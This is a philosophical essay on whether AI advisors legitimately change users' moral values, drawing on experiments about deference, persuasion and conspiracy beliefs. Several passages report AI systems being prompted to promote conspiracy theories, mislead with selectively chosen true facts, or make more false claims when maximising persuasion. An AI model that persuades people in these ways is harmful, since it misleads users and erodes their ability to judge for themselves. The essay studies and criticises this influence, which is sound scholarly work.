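An AI advisor's influence may also cause harm across many conversations that can't be found in any single one. Benn and Lazar argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that objections to AI-driven influence, including the charge of manipulation, are stronger against the structure as a whole than against particular interactions. Neighbours influence people in many different directions, while one company's advisor could influence millions of people in the same direction. Someone could object to this even if every user was content.

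The second objection is weaker as an answer to the warning about American values. A grandmother who expects children to take their values from their elders may not care about authenticity. She could still object when a chatbot takes the elders' place, because she thinks values should come from the family. Aboodi's point does show that the grandmother's standard of legitimacy would differ from that of Buijsman and colleagues, and that a test based on individual autonomy would miss part of her complaint.

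### The problem of upbringing

Almost every condition above, read strictly, would make ordinary upbringing illegitimate. Parents teach children to be honest and to share long before the children can weigh the reasons, and they use praise, disapproval, nagging and stories that aren't true. A five-year-old can't leave, and adults can hardly remember how they were taught.

This result would undermine the test. When Ana judges what her advisor tells her, she relies on a sense of fairness and a respect for evidence that she acquired largely as a child. If she acquired these through an illegitimate process, it is hard to see how relying on them could make any later change legitimate.

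The legitimacy of an upbringing may depend on whether it leaves people able to question what they were taught. A household that teaches its religion and answers a teenager's doubts leaves her able to question it later, while one that punishes doubt until she can't entertain it does not. This test is more promising than exempting children on the grounds that they can't yet reason for themselves, since a cult could say the same of adults who can't yet see the point of its teaching. The test also partly answers Pereboom's series of cases. Plum's training in the third case is illegitimate if it left him unable to question his selfishness, but not merely because it happened early.

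Whether people can change their minds again is a weaker test, because most advisors pass it, including one that chose the order of its arguments to move Ana to 100. To fail that advisor, we would have to hold it to a stricter standard than we hold parents to. There are reasons to do so, since Ana is an adult who can follow arguments and the advisor isn't responsible for raising her.

### What a fair process is evidence of

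Values can be good or bad whether or not the process that produced them was fair, as in the earlier cases about contempt for immigrants. In another of Mele's cases, a more extreme one, manipulators secretly replace a man's values overnight. He enjoyed killing, but he wakes up with the values of an exceptionally kind person and spends the day helping people. He may deserve no credit for it. But if kindness is better than cruelty, his values improved, and a test that didn't count this change as an improvement would not be measuring improvement.

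Manipulation can even help someone keep to a decision they made themselves. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as plausibly right on balance, although an honest way would have been better.

If the influence was legitimate, the person has no complaint about how the advisor treated her, and she was able to resist the change or turn back. That is worth knowing even if we never find out whether her values improved. It can also be evidence that they did, because people who are able to leave a process may do so when they have good reasons.

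Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 in 100 people who freely explore a kind of music come to love it if it is good, and 30 in 100 if it isn't. The cult gets 95 in 100 members to love whatever it chooses. Daniel's love of jazz then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of jazz being good, while Elsa's has a ratio of 1. Her love isn't evidence of whether jazz is good, because the cult was equally likely to produce it either way.

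The same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben if there is a common standard and exactly one of them improved. If both changed freely and the same numbers hold for moral values, the evidence for each cancels out. If Ana changed freely and Ben's advisor would have persuaded him regardless, the ratio is 2 in favour of Ana. The fact that Ben holds his new values is then no evidence for them, but how he came to hold them doesn't count against them either.

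This argument assumes that people left to themselves are more likely to adopt better values than worse ones. If they tend to talk themselves out of burdensome duties, the ratio for a free change could fall below 1. The argument also assumes that Ana used her freedom. Even if she could question the advisor at every step, she may have simply taken its word. Experiments on how people respond to an advisor's reasons can help show how common this is.

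## Whether people respond to the advisor's reasons or only to its recommendation

Suppose the advisor tells Ana to send her money to a malaria charity instead of the parish roof fund, and explains that a child's life matters as much in one country as in another. Ana may think this over, agree, and change her mind. Or she may go along with the advice because the advisor usually seems sensible. That would be deference, which means adopting a view because the advisor holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Agreement and deference can also mix, since people often give weight to both an argument and whoever makes it.

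### Deference and understanding

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) illustrates the difference with two friends deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who trusts him, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. Either way, she learns that it is raining. But if she later finds out that Rahij is a liar, she still has a reason to believe it was raining only if she saw the rain herself.

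They call learning of the window kind "inspiration", and it doesn't require a reliable or even a sincere speaker. In another of their examples, Rahij keeps joking that Sonja, a biologist, got the statistics wrong in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her realise that she did. An AI system could likewise help someone see a moral reason even if it has no moral beliefs.

In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2019) similarly distinguishes teaching that gives people second-hand knowledge from teaching that gives them first-hand knowledge. According to Jones and Schroeter (2014), Hills thinks someone can learn from another person what the moral reasons are, but can't get moral understanding that way. A man who has learned only that he shouldn't mock a colleague's stammer may know this and still not see that he shouldn't mock her accent either.

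Others view deference more favorably. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that understanding is worth more than knowledge alone, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on moral advice one knows to be reliable. Jones and Schroeter argue that people who deliberate well together sometimes have to defer a little, and that refusing to defer because one trusts oneself too much can derail the discussion.

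For single decisions this seems right. If Ana has an hour to decide whether to report a colleague, and a wise friend tells her to do it, she should probably listen. It is less clear that deference can change her values, because a person who collects verdicts one at a time may never acquire the standard behind them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that users who never gained any moral understanding from an advisor will go back to their earlier moral state once they can no longer consult it. So if Ana deferred all year, her values may not have changed at all. (Deference can also be a first step. Children take their parents' word that they should share, and many of them later see why.)

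### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) looked for two signs of deference. If people defer because they respect an advisor, the same words should be more persuasive coming from an advisor they respect more. If people defer to the recommendation itself, removing the reasons should make little difference.

In their first experiment, 189 participants in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma was followed by four sentences of advice arguing for either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy.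 Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

People who read selfish advice answered closer to the selfish end than people who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points under one label and about 15 under the other. The small difference between the labels could easily be due to chance. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system (57.6 to 51.1 out of 100). They also rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39, against 79 for the altruistic advice. Everyone received one kind of advice or the other, so the experiment can't show how far each kind moved people from the answers they would have given without advice.

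The second experiment, with 490 people, did measure this. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then consulted "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. The useless version told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Whichever version they had consulted, they then saw sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from AdviceAI but was taken from the first experiment. Finally, they judged the dilemma again.

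After the useful version, altruistic advice moved people about 6 points towards the altruistic end, and selfish advice moved them about 18 points towards the selfish end. After the useless version, the shifts were about 11 and 18 points, so AdviceAI's earlier nonsense had no detectable effect on its influence. Judging by the published margins of error, the nonsense could have narrowed the 24-point gap between the two kinds of advice by about 5 points at most. But participants may have thought the useless version had improved, because their rating of it rose to about zero once they had read the final advice.

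In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave all 663 participants the useful version and only selfish advice. One group read the same reasons as before. A second group read a bare recommendation to sell for more money, padded to a similar length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third group read that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward for shrewdness.

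Together, the people given good reasons and those given no reasons moved 8.4 points towards the selfish end, from 25.3 to 16.9, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people 6.9 points towards the altruistic end. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer case by case, accepting a recommendation that seems good enough unless something in it is obviously wrong.

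### How much these results show

The finding that good reasons added nothing is less certain than it may sound. The study was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is nearly 9 points given how widely the final answers varied. That is more than the whole average shift. The group with no reasons moved 6.9 points, so if the two groups were about equal in size, the group with good reasons must have moved about 10. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

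Even exact equality wouldn't prove that participants deferred to the advisor. The restated dilemma mentioned the higher price, and anyone can see why a person might want an extra $100. A participant could have read the bare recommendation, thought of the money, and changed her mind for a reason of her own. In that case the recommendation worked like Rahij's joke. Landes and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their design can't exclude this alternative.

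Participants' self-reports also don't establish whether they responded to the reasons. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't shifted detectably more. Most participants also said AdviceAI hadn't affected their answers.

A better test of understanding would use a new case, much as Lyu and colleagues did with policies. After advice about a promise to an uncle, for example, people could judge a promise to a neighbour without advice. They should apply the advisor's reason to the new case if they understood it, but they will have nothing to apply if they only accepted the recommendation.

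The study also has more ordinary limits. The participants were people in the UK who take online surveys, the dilemmas were small, and the advice was four sentences from a model that is now two years old. Landes and colleagues didn't check whether the shifts lasted, and they hadn't predicted the backfire.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, reports that AI recommendations influenced moral judgements more when they came with reasoning, and that those with reasoning had about as much influence as social pressure from other people. The researchers take this to mean that participants worked the AI system's arguments into their own thinking. They may be right, but many participants mentioned the system's intellectual superiority, so a fluent argument may have impressed them as a sign of competence and made them defer more.

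### Advice on whether to push a stranger

Research on this question started with Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking them to judge a dilemma of this kind. When the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley was to push a stranger off a bridge into its path, the advice reversed the majority view.

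Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made still leaned towards whichever advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its effect. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified their advisor and the advice. It therefore describes attentive readers, and the effect on the other 59% could be different.

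*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*) reports a later experiment by the same team, from May 2023. The 1,269 people in the analysis read advice for or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". Among those who read ChatGPT's advice with an argument, 70% of people told to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of people told not to. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%.

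This partly replicates the laptop experiment, but with a different dilemma, far higher stakes, and participants who read a transcript instead of talking to the system. Cutting the argument also made the advice shorter, which Landes and colleagues avoided by adding padding. The pattern was much the same for the human advisor, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that the dilemma itself is the cause, because any advice offers an easy way out of a painful choice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found AI and human advisors about equally influential in two studies with 1,925 people in total, though some decisions, particularly those driven by negative emotions, were hard to influence.

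### The symmetry test

Krügel and colleagues' percentages can also be arranged to show how many people ended up agreeing with the advice they received:

| Source and form of the advice | Agreed when told to push | Agreed when told not to push | First share divided by second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 73% | 0.96 |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 82% | 0.91 |
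| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 81% | 0.96 |

When ChatGPT gave a recommendation without reasons, 77% of participants agreed with it, whichever side it took, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether the advice was good.

This suggests testing an advisor by using a coin toss to choose which side of a moral question it argues for, then measuring how often people move towards that side. If they move equally often whether the advisor argues for the better side or the worse one, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the cult that could make its members love any music. In that case, Ana's moving towards the side her advisor argued for is no evidence that she moved in the right direction.

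If 60 in 100 people move towards whichever side the advisor takes, then the advisor moves as many people when it takes the worse side as when it takes the better one. We can conclude this without knowing which side is better.

Unequal rates are harder to interpret. Suppose the advisor moves 60 in 100 people when it argues for helping strangers and 40 in 100 when it argues for helping family. The case for strangers could be better, or just easier to make in a chat window. To find out whether better positions generally have an advantage, researchers would have to start with questions that have agreed answers, such as whether slavery is wrong. Suppose the advisor moved 60 in 100 people when it argued for the right answers and 40 in 100 when it argued for the wrong ones. If Ana's question was enough like those, she would be 1.5 times as likely (60/40) to move if the advisor's position was the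 better one than if it was the worse one. Her moving would then raise the probability that its position was better from 50% to 60%. If she had listened and not moved, the ratio would be 40/60, and the probability would fall to 40%.

A proper symmetry test needs people's judgements from before the advice as well as after. In the experiment with the useful and useless advisors, selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice did. This may be because people started near the altruistic end of the scale and had more room to move away from it, and hardly anyone would take it as evidence that breaking a promise to one's uncle is better. The table has a related weakness, because most people oppose pushing the stranger anyway, and many who agreed with the advice not to push probably held that view already.

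Researchers have come closer to such a test with factual beliefs, where they know the answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compares AI systems that argued for conspiracy theories with ones that argued against them. On average, debunking had no inherent advantage in changing beliefs, but it was more likely to produce very large changes. So a modest change may be weak evidence of which side was right, though a very large one is stronger evidence, at least for conspiracy theories. Whether this also holds for moral questions is unknown.

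An average can also hide differences between people, since some may move mostly towards better arguments and others mostly towards worse ones, and the two groups could cancel out. Ana can try a rough version of the test on herself by opening a new conversation and asking for the best case for the parish. If that moves her back just as far, she has little reason to trust either shift. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments.

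### An advisor that chooses its side well

Even if an advisor can persuade people of anything, its recommendation may still be evidence of which side is right, because outside an experiment the recommendation isn't assigned at random. Similarly, a skilled barrister could argue for either side in court, but if she tells a friend in private which side she thinks is right, her opinion is worth something.

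Suppose an advisor picks the better side of moral questions 70% of the time and is equally persuasive when it is right and when it is wrong. Its recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, in favor of the side it picks. Ana, who consults the advisor, has this evidence as soon as she reads the recommendation. Whether the arguments then persuade her doesn't change the ratio, because they would have persuaded her just as often if the advisor had picked the worse side.

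So deferring to a well-chosen recommendation can be more reasonable than being persuaded by arguments that would have worked for either side. This doesn't conflict with Hills's objections to deference, because they concern what a person understands, and the ratio measures only how likely the recommendation is to be right. Ana could reach the right answer every time by following a reliable advisor, without ever understanding why it is right.

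In the conspiracy experiments, when the AI systems followed instructions, debunking shifted what people were willing to post on social media about three times as much as promoting a conspiracy did. Including the conversations in which systems refused to promote a conspiracy raised the difference to 28-fold, which gives some idea of how much a system's choice of side can add.

This reply depends on the advisor choosing well, and the evidence on moral questions isn't encouraging. In 2022, ChatGPT gave answers both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two classic dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and raises the possibility that the developers' ethical views may be part of the reason. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments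 in which language models changed their answers between logically equivalent wordings of a dilemma, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

If an advisor picks the better side 80% of the time when it responds to the substance of a question, its recommendation has a ratio of 4. If the wording decides half of its answers, and those are right only half the time, it is right 65% of the time overall and the ratio falls to about 1.9. Newer models may be less affected by wording, but consistency alone wouldn't make their recommendations reliable. An advisor that always favours strangers over family would give the same answer to Ana's question every time, whether or not that answer was right.

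If a company or a political movement chooses which side the advisor takes, the recommendation is only as good as that organisation's judgement, no matter how well the advisor could have chosen by itself.

### How strong the influence has become

An advisor's success in persuading someone is weaker evidence that their values improved when the advisor is better at arguing for whatever side it is given. Suppose an advisor persuades 60 in 100 people when it argues for a better position and 40 in 100 when it argues for a worse one. It is then 1.5 times as likely to succeed with the better position. If it improves until those figures are 95 and 90, it is less than 1.06 times as likely.

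*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports the Save the Children donation experiment, also measures how well AI systems shift opinions about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, had them talk by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and asked again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points out of 100. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them former world champions, by 8.3. Most of the debaters returned after about eight more hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, and raised agreement by 9.7 points.

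Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. The systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the systems write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or not, correlated closely with how persuasive it was.

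This seems to conflict with the finding that good reasons add nothing, but people may know little about a policy, so that each claim is new to them, whereas nobody needs an explanation of why $300 is more than $200. People may also have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be closer to deference than to understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

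Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation thus produces little lasting change that could count as a new value. Ana had a year of conversations, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

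These experiments measure how much AI systems can change people's views, but not whether the systems are more persuasive when they argue for the better policy. The researchers fixed the positions in advance, and the debaters had voted for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. A symmetry test would have the same systems argue against all ten positions. If that also moved people by about 14 points, a voter's change of mind after such a conversation would be little evidence of which policy was better.

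## Whether the person is better informed or more consistent

An advisor that can argue for either side may still leave people better informed or with more consistent views. Both look like improvements we can check without first deciding whether Ana or Ben has the right priorities. To check whether Ana is better informed, we compare her beliefs before and after the advice with the facts, which is more modest than asking what she would want if she knew everything. To check whether she is more consistent, we look for contradictions among the things she accepts.

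### Basic and derived values

A derived value follows from another value and a belief about the facts. A basic value doesn't depend on another value in this way. If Ana has always minded animal suffering but doesn't know how pigs live on large farms, her approval of ham is derived. It no longer follows once her advisor tells her, accurately, that many farmers keep breeding sows for weeks in crates too narrow to turn round in, but her basic view of suffering stays the same.

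We can check whether a changed value is derived by imagining that the fact behind it were no longer true. If Ana would buy ham from a farm that keeps its pigs well, her objection was to the suffering. If she would still refuse, something else has changed too. Perhaps she now thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food at all, which facts about crates can't establish. Ben knew about the crates when he was a vegetarian and still does, so this information can't explain why he changed.

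New information can also change a basic value. Someone who never cared about animals might start caring after watching a film of a slaughterhouse. She is better informed, but people will disagree about whether the film showed her a reason to care or only affected her emotions, and the information test can't settle that.

Correcting a belief improves a derived value only if the basic value behind it is sound. Suppose a man despises the immigrants in his town but supports free language classes for them because he thinks the classes encourage them to leave for the city. He then learns that the classes help them settle in the town, and starts campaigning against the classes. He is better informed, and his new view fits his contempt better than the old one did.

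### Two accurate briefings

Even with a sound basic value, someone can learn only true things and still end up misled, because an advisor has to choose which facts to mention. Two advisors might give the following briefings on whether to eat meat:

| First briefing | Second briefing |
|---|---|
| Many farmers keep breeding sows in crates too narrow to turn round in. | Some farmers keep pigs outdoors with room to root and wallow. |
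| Many hatcheries kill the male chicks of laying breeds soon after they hatch. | Harvesting crops also kills wild animals, such as mice. |
| Producing beef releases far more greenhouse gas than producing beans. | Many of the world's poorest families depend on livestock for income. |

Everything in both briefings is true and relevant. A reader of the first may come to see eating meat as cruel, and a reader of the second may come to see it as part of a decent life. Each reader has learned three facts, so both pass the information test.

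Learning more can move someone further from the view she would hold if she knew everything. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts of equal weight, ten on each side. Someone who knows none of them or all 20 is evenly balanced, but someone who knows only the ten on one side leans toward that side.

Ana can protect herself somewhat by asking how the advisor chose its facts. If a question this large always has at least ten facts on each side, an advisor that looks for ten on one side will find them whether or not that side is right. Finding them then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for either side. The ten facts would be stronger evidence if the advisor had drawn them at random.

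The conspiracy theory experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how far accurate claims can mislead. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of these theories were false. A standard version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the system to use only accurate arguments, the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. The effect on belief shrank partly because the system failed to argue for the theory in some conversations. In those where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect.

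A few false claims remained, so this isn't a pure test of selectively using true claims. But belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

When the system argued against the theories under the same accuracy rule, it lowered belief by 11 points, so the rule did favour the truth on balance, presumably because a false theory has fewer good facts behind it. A question like Ana's may have plenty of good facts on both sides, and then a rule against false claims would do little to restrain an advisor arguing for either side.

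### Whether persuasive AI systems inform people

The strongest evidence that AI systems can inform people as they persuade them also comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed such a theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it. Some then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, while the others discussed an unrelated topic with it. The first group's belief fell by 16.8 points more than the second group's in one experiment, and by 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, the researchers asked again after two months and found no sign that belief had recovered.

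A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. The conversations didn't detectably reduce belief in the few cases where someone had named a conspiracy that really happened. Participants also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, as one would expect if correcting the belief had also changed an attitude derived from it. But Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reports that most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

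In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for what caused the effect by removing possible causes one at a time. The usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The drop was about the same (11.6 points) when they told the system to inform people instead of persuading them, and not clearly smaller when they warned participants that it would try to change their minds. When they told it to persuade without facts or arguments, the drop shrank to 3.8 points. Each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so the other features may still make smaller contributions.

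These results suggest less deference than the laptop experiments did, perhaps because conspiracy theories include factual claims that new evidence can contradict. But correcting someone's belief doesn't necessarily make them a better judge of the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with AI systems lowered people's belief in misinformation but didn't make them lastingly better at recognising it.

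The results are less reassuring when developers or users push a system to be as persuasive as possible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

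The instruction also made some of the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received it, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The model also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. The person therefore heard roughly 15 true claims and ten false ones, instead of at most about eight true and two false. Whether that person was better informed depends on whether we measure the number of true claims they heard or the share of claims that were true.

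The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it didn't become more persuasive. If the false claims were a by-product, a company that trained an advisor only to be persuasive could make it less truthful without anyone wanting it to lie.

People seem unable to correct for this themselves. In the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. In the conspiracy experiments, participants reported hearing more new information from the system that promoted their theory than from the one that argued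 against it. Ana's report that she has learned a great deal from her advisor is therefore poor evidence that she is better informed.

Someone else would have to check the claims in her transcripts and then look for important facts that the advisor left out. If she still holds her new view of meat after hearing those facts, the information test gives it some support. The conspiracy experiments suggest that such corrections can work. In one, a system with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points, and a second conversation that corrected its false claims brought belief to about six points below its starting level. But this correction came straight after the persuasion, and the effects of a year of selective facts may be harder to undo.

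### Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

The philosopher John Rawls described a procedure for making moral views fit together, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can revise either, and she goes back and forth until they agree. A new case may upset the agreement, and then she has to revise again.

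Suppose Ana accepts three claims before she talks to her advisor:

1. Causing serious suffering for a small pleasure is wrong.
2. Buying farmed meat causes serious suffering for a small pleasure.
3. Buying farmed meat is not wrong.

Any two of these can be true together, but they can't all be true. Ana can restore consistency by giving up any one of them:

| Claim she gives up | How she might explain it | What she does |
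|---|---|---|
| The first | The principle is about people, and animals don't count in the same way. | Keeps buying meat |
| The second | One shopper makes no difference to how many animals farmers raise, or Sunday lunch with the family is no small pleasure. | Keeps buying meat |
| The third | Buying meat seemed harmless only because everyone around her did it. | Stops buying meat |

All three repairs make her equally consistent, so testing for consistency can't show which is best. Better information might help with the second claim by showing whether one shopper makes a difference, but it won't show whether Sunday lunch is a small pleasure.

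In practice, whoever suggests how to resolve the contradiction may determine which claim Ana gives up. Asking how she can still think that buying meat isn't wrong invites her to give up the third claim, while asking whether she really meant her principle to cover pigs invites her to give up the first. Both questions are fair. The more contradictions the advisor finds, the more outcomes it can steer her towards. If Ana has five separate contradictions like this one, there are 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, ways to resolve them by giving up one claim from each.

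Consistency alone doesn't determine which claim she should give up. Suppose she is 95% confident in the first claim, 90% in the second and 60% in the third. At most two of the three can be true, so her confidence in them should total no more than 200%, but it totals 245%. She could remove the extra 45 points by lowering the third claim to 15% or the first to 50%. The natural choice is to lower the third, because she is least sure of it, and that is sensible if her confidence is a good guide to what is right. But someone raised on a farm might have started with 60% in the first claim and 95% in the third. An advisor can also change her confidence beforehand, for example by describing the crates vividly.

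Becoming consistent can even add mistakes. Suppose there are moral facts, and that only Ana's third claim is false. If she rejects the first claim to make her views consistent, she has two mistakes instead of one, because she denies a true principle and still holds the false claim about meat. If she chose which claim to reject at random, she would have a one in three chance of ending up with no mistakes and a two in three chance of having two.

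As a vegetarian, Ben accepted the first two claims and rejected the third, so his views on meat were already consistent. If he now eats meat because he has given up the first claim, his views are still consistent. By this test, Ana's views would count as improved and Ben's would not, but only because hers were inconsistent to begin with. Hers would also have counted as improved if she had given up the first claim and kept eating meat.

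### Consistent but appalling values

A person's values can be consistent and still be appalling. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible, and whose values contain no contradiction that would give him a reason to stop.

Inconsistency can also keep someone decent. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has grown up believing that it is wrong to help a slave escape. He helps Jim anyway, because he can't bring himself to turn in a friend, and he thinks himself wicked for it. He could have made his conduct fit his principles by handing Jim over.

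The best-known reply is to require more than agreement between a person's principles and judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed from Rawls's work, she also has to consider rival moral views, the arguments for them, and what is known about psychology and society. This would help Huck, because he accepts the principle he was taught only because he has false beliefs about Black people and has never heard the case against slavery. The honest advisor did something similar on a small scale when it asked a man how he would judge the same conduct in his cousins, which tested his contempt against his other beliefs.

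Wide reflective equilibrium wouldn't necessarily help Caligula, who may know every rival view and have no false beliefs. Some philosophers worry less about his case because real people start with many more commitments, including some that conflict with cruelty. But more commitments also allow more ways of reconciling them. Ana could consider every rival view and still settle near either end of the scale, as in the earlier example with the arguments from distance and loyalty.

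Richard Brandt also objected that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them credible if they had no credibility to begin with. Defenders can answer that considered judgements do have some credibility, because people make them under conditions that usually produce good judgement. If so, the test's strength depends partly on the judgements a person starts with, and two people who start with different ones may both pass.

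### How often moral choices change without an advisor

We need to know how often people change their answers without an advisor's influence before we credit or blame an advisor for a change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life to gain, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People took part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and the main results cover the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features reshuffled to make them harder to recognise.

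Even without an advisor, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were more consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features conflicted. The figures include changes within a single session, which typically lasted about 22 minutes, so they don't measure only changes of mind over days.

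If someone departs from her usual answer at random 6% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 11% of the time (2 × 0.06 × 0.94), because either one could be the unusual answer. If she does so 20% of the time, they will differ 32% of the time.

Suppose 40% of people give a different answer after talking with an advisor. If 11% would have done so anyway, a changed answer is 3.6 times as likely with the advisor as without it. If 32% would have, it is only 1.25 times as likely, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the advisor had any effect. Ana's choice between her parish and distant strangers is probably one of the harder questions.

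Random changes like these are less of a problem in experiments that compare groups. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, for example, they should have affected both groups about equally, so they are unlikely to explain why the groups diverged. With one person, it helps to ask more than once. If Ana would depart from her old answer only 20% of the time by chance, and her answers are independent, the probability of her giving the new answer five times in a row by chance is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%. Five new answers in a row would therefore show a real change, though not what caused it.

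The background rate may be higher over a year. Keswani and colleagues also built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They expect larger changes over longer periods. A good comparison for Ana is therefore people like her who spent the same year without an advisor.

The kidney study also gives a reason to be wary of gains in consistency. People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients, and many relied on fewer as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them or just getting tired, and their choices alone can't show which. An advisor that persuaded Ana to judge every charity only by its cost per life saved could likewise make her more consistent by getting her to ignore most of what she used to consider.

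## Whether the change corrected an identifiable error

We could judge whether a change in values was an improvement by looking for a mistake that the change removed. A consistency test looks at a person's whole set of values, but this test looks only at the step from the old values to the new ones, so we don't need to know which values are ultimately right. Similarly, someone who notices that a restaurant bill lists the same soup twice can correct it without knowing what the total should be.

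### Taylor's argument from transitions

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor blames much scepticism about moral argument on a demand for criteria, by which he means considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. People in deep disagreements rarely find such criteria. Ana's friend might cite lives saved per pound and Ben's priest might cite the duties of kinship, but neither would accept the other's measure as decisive.

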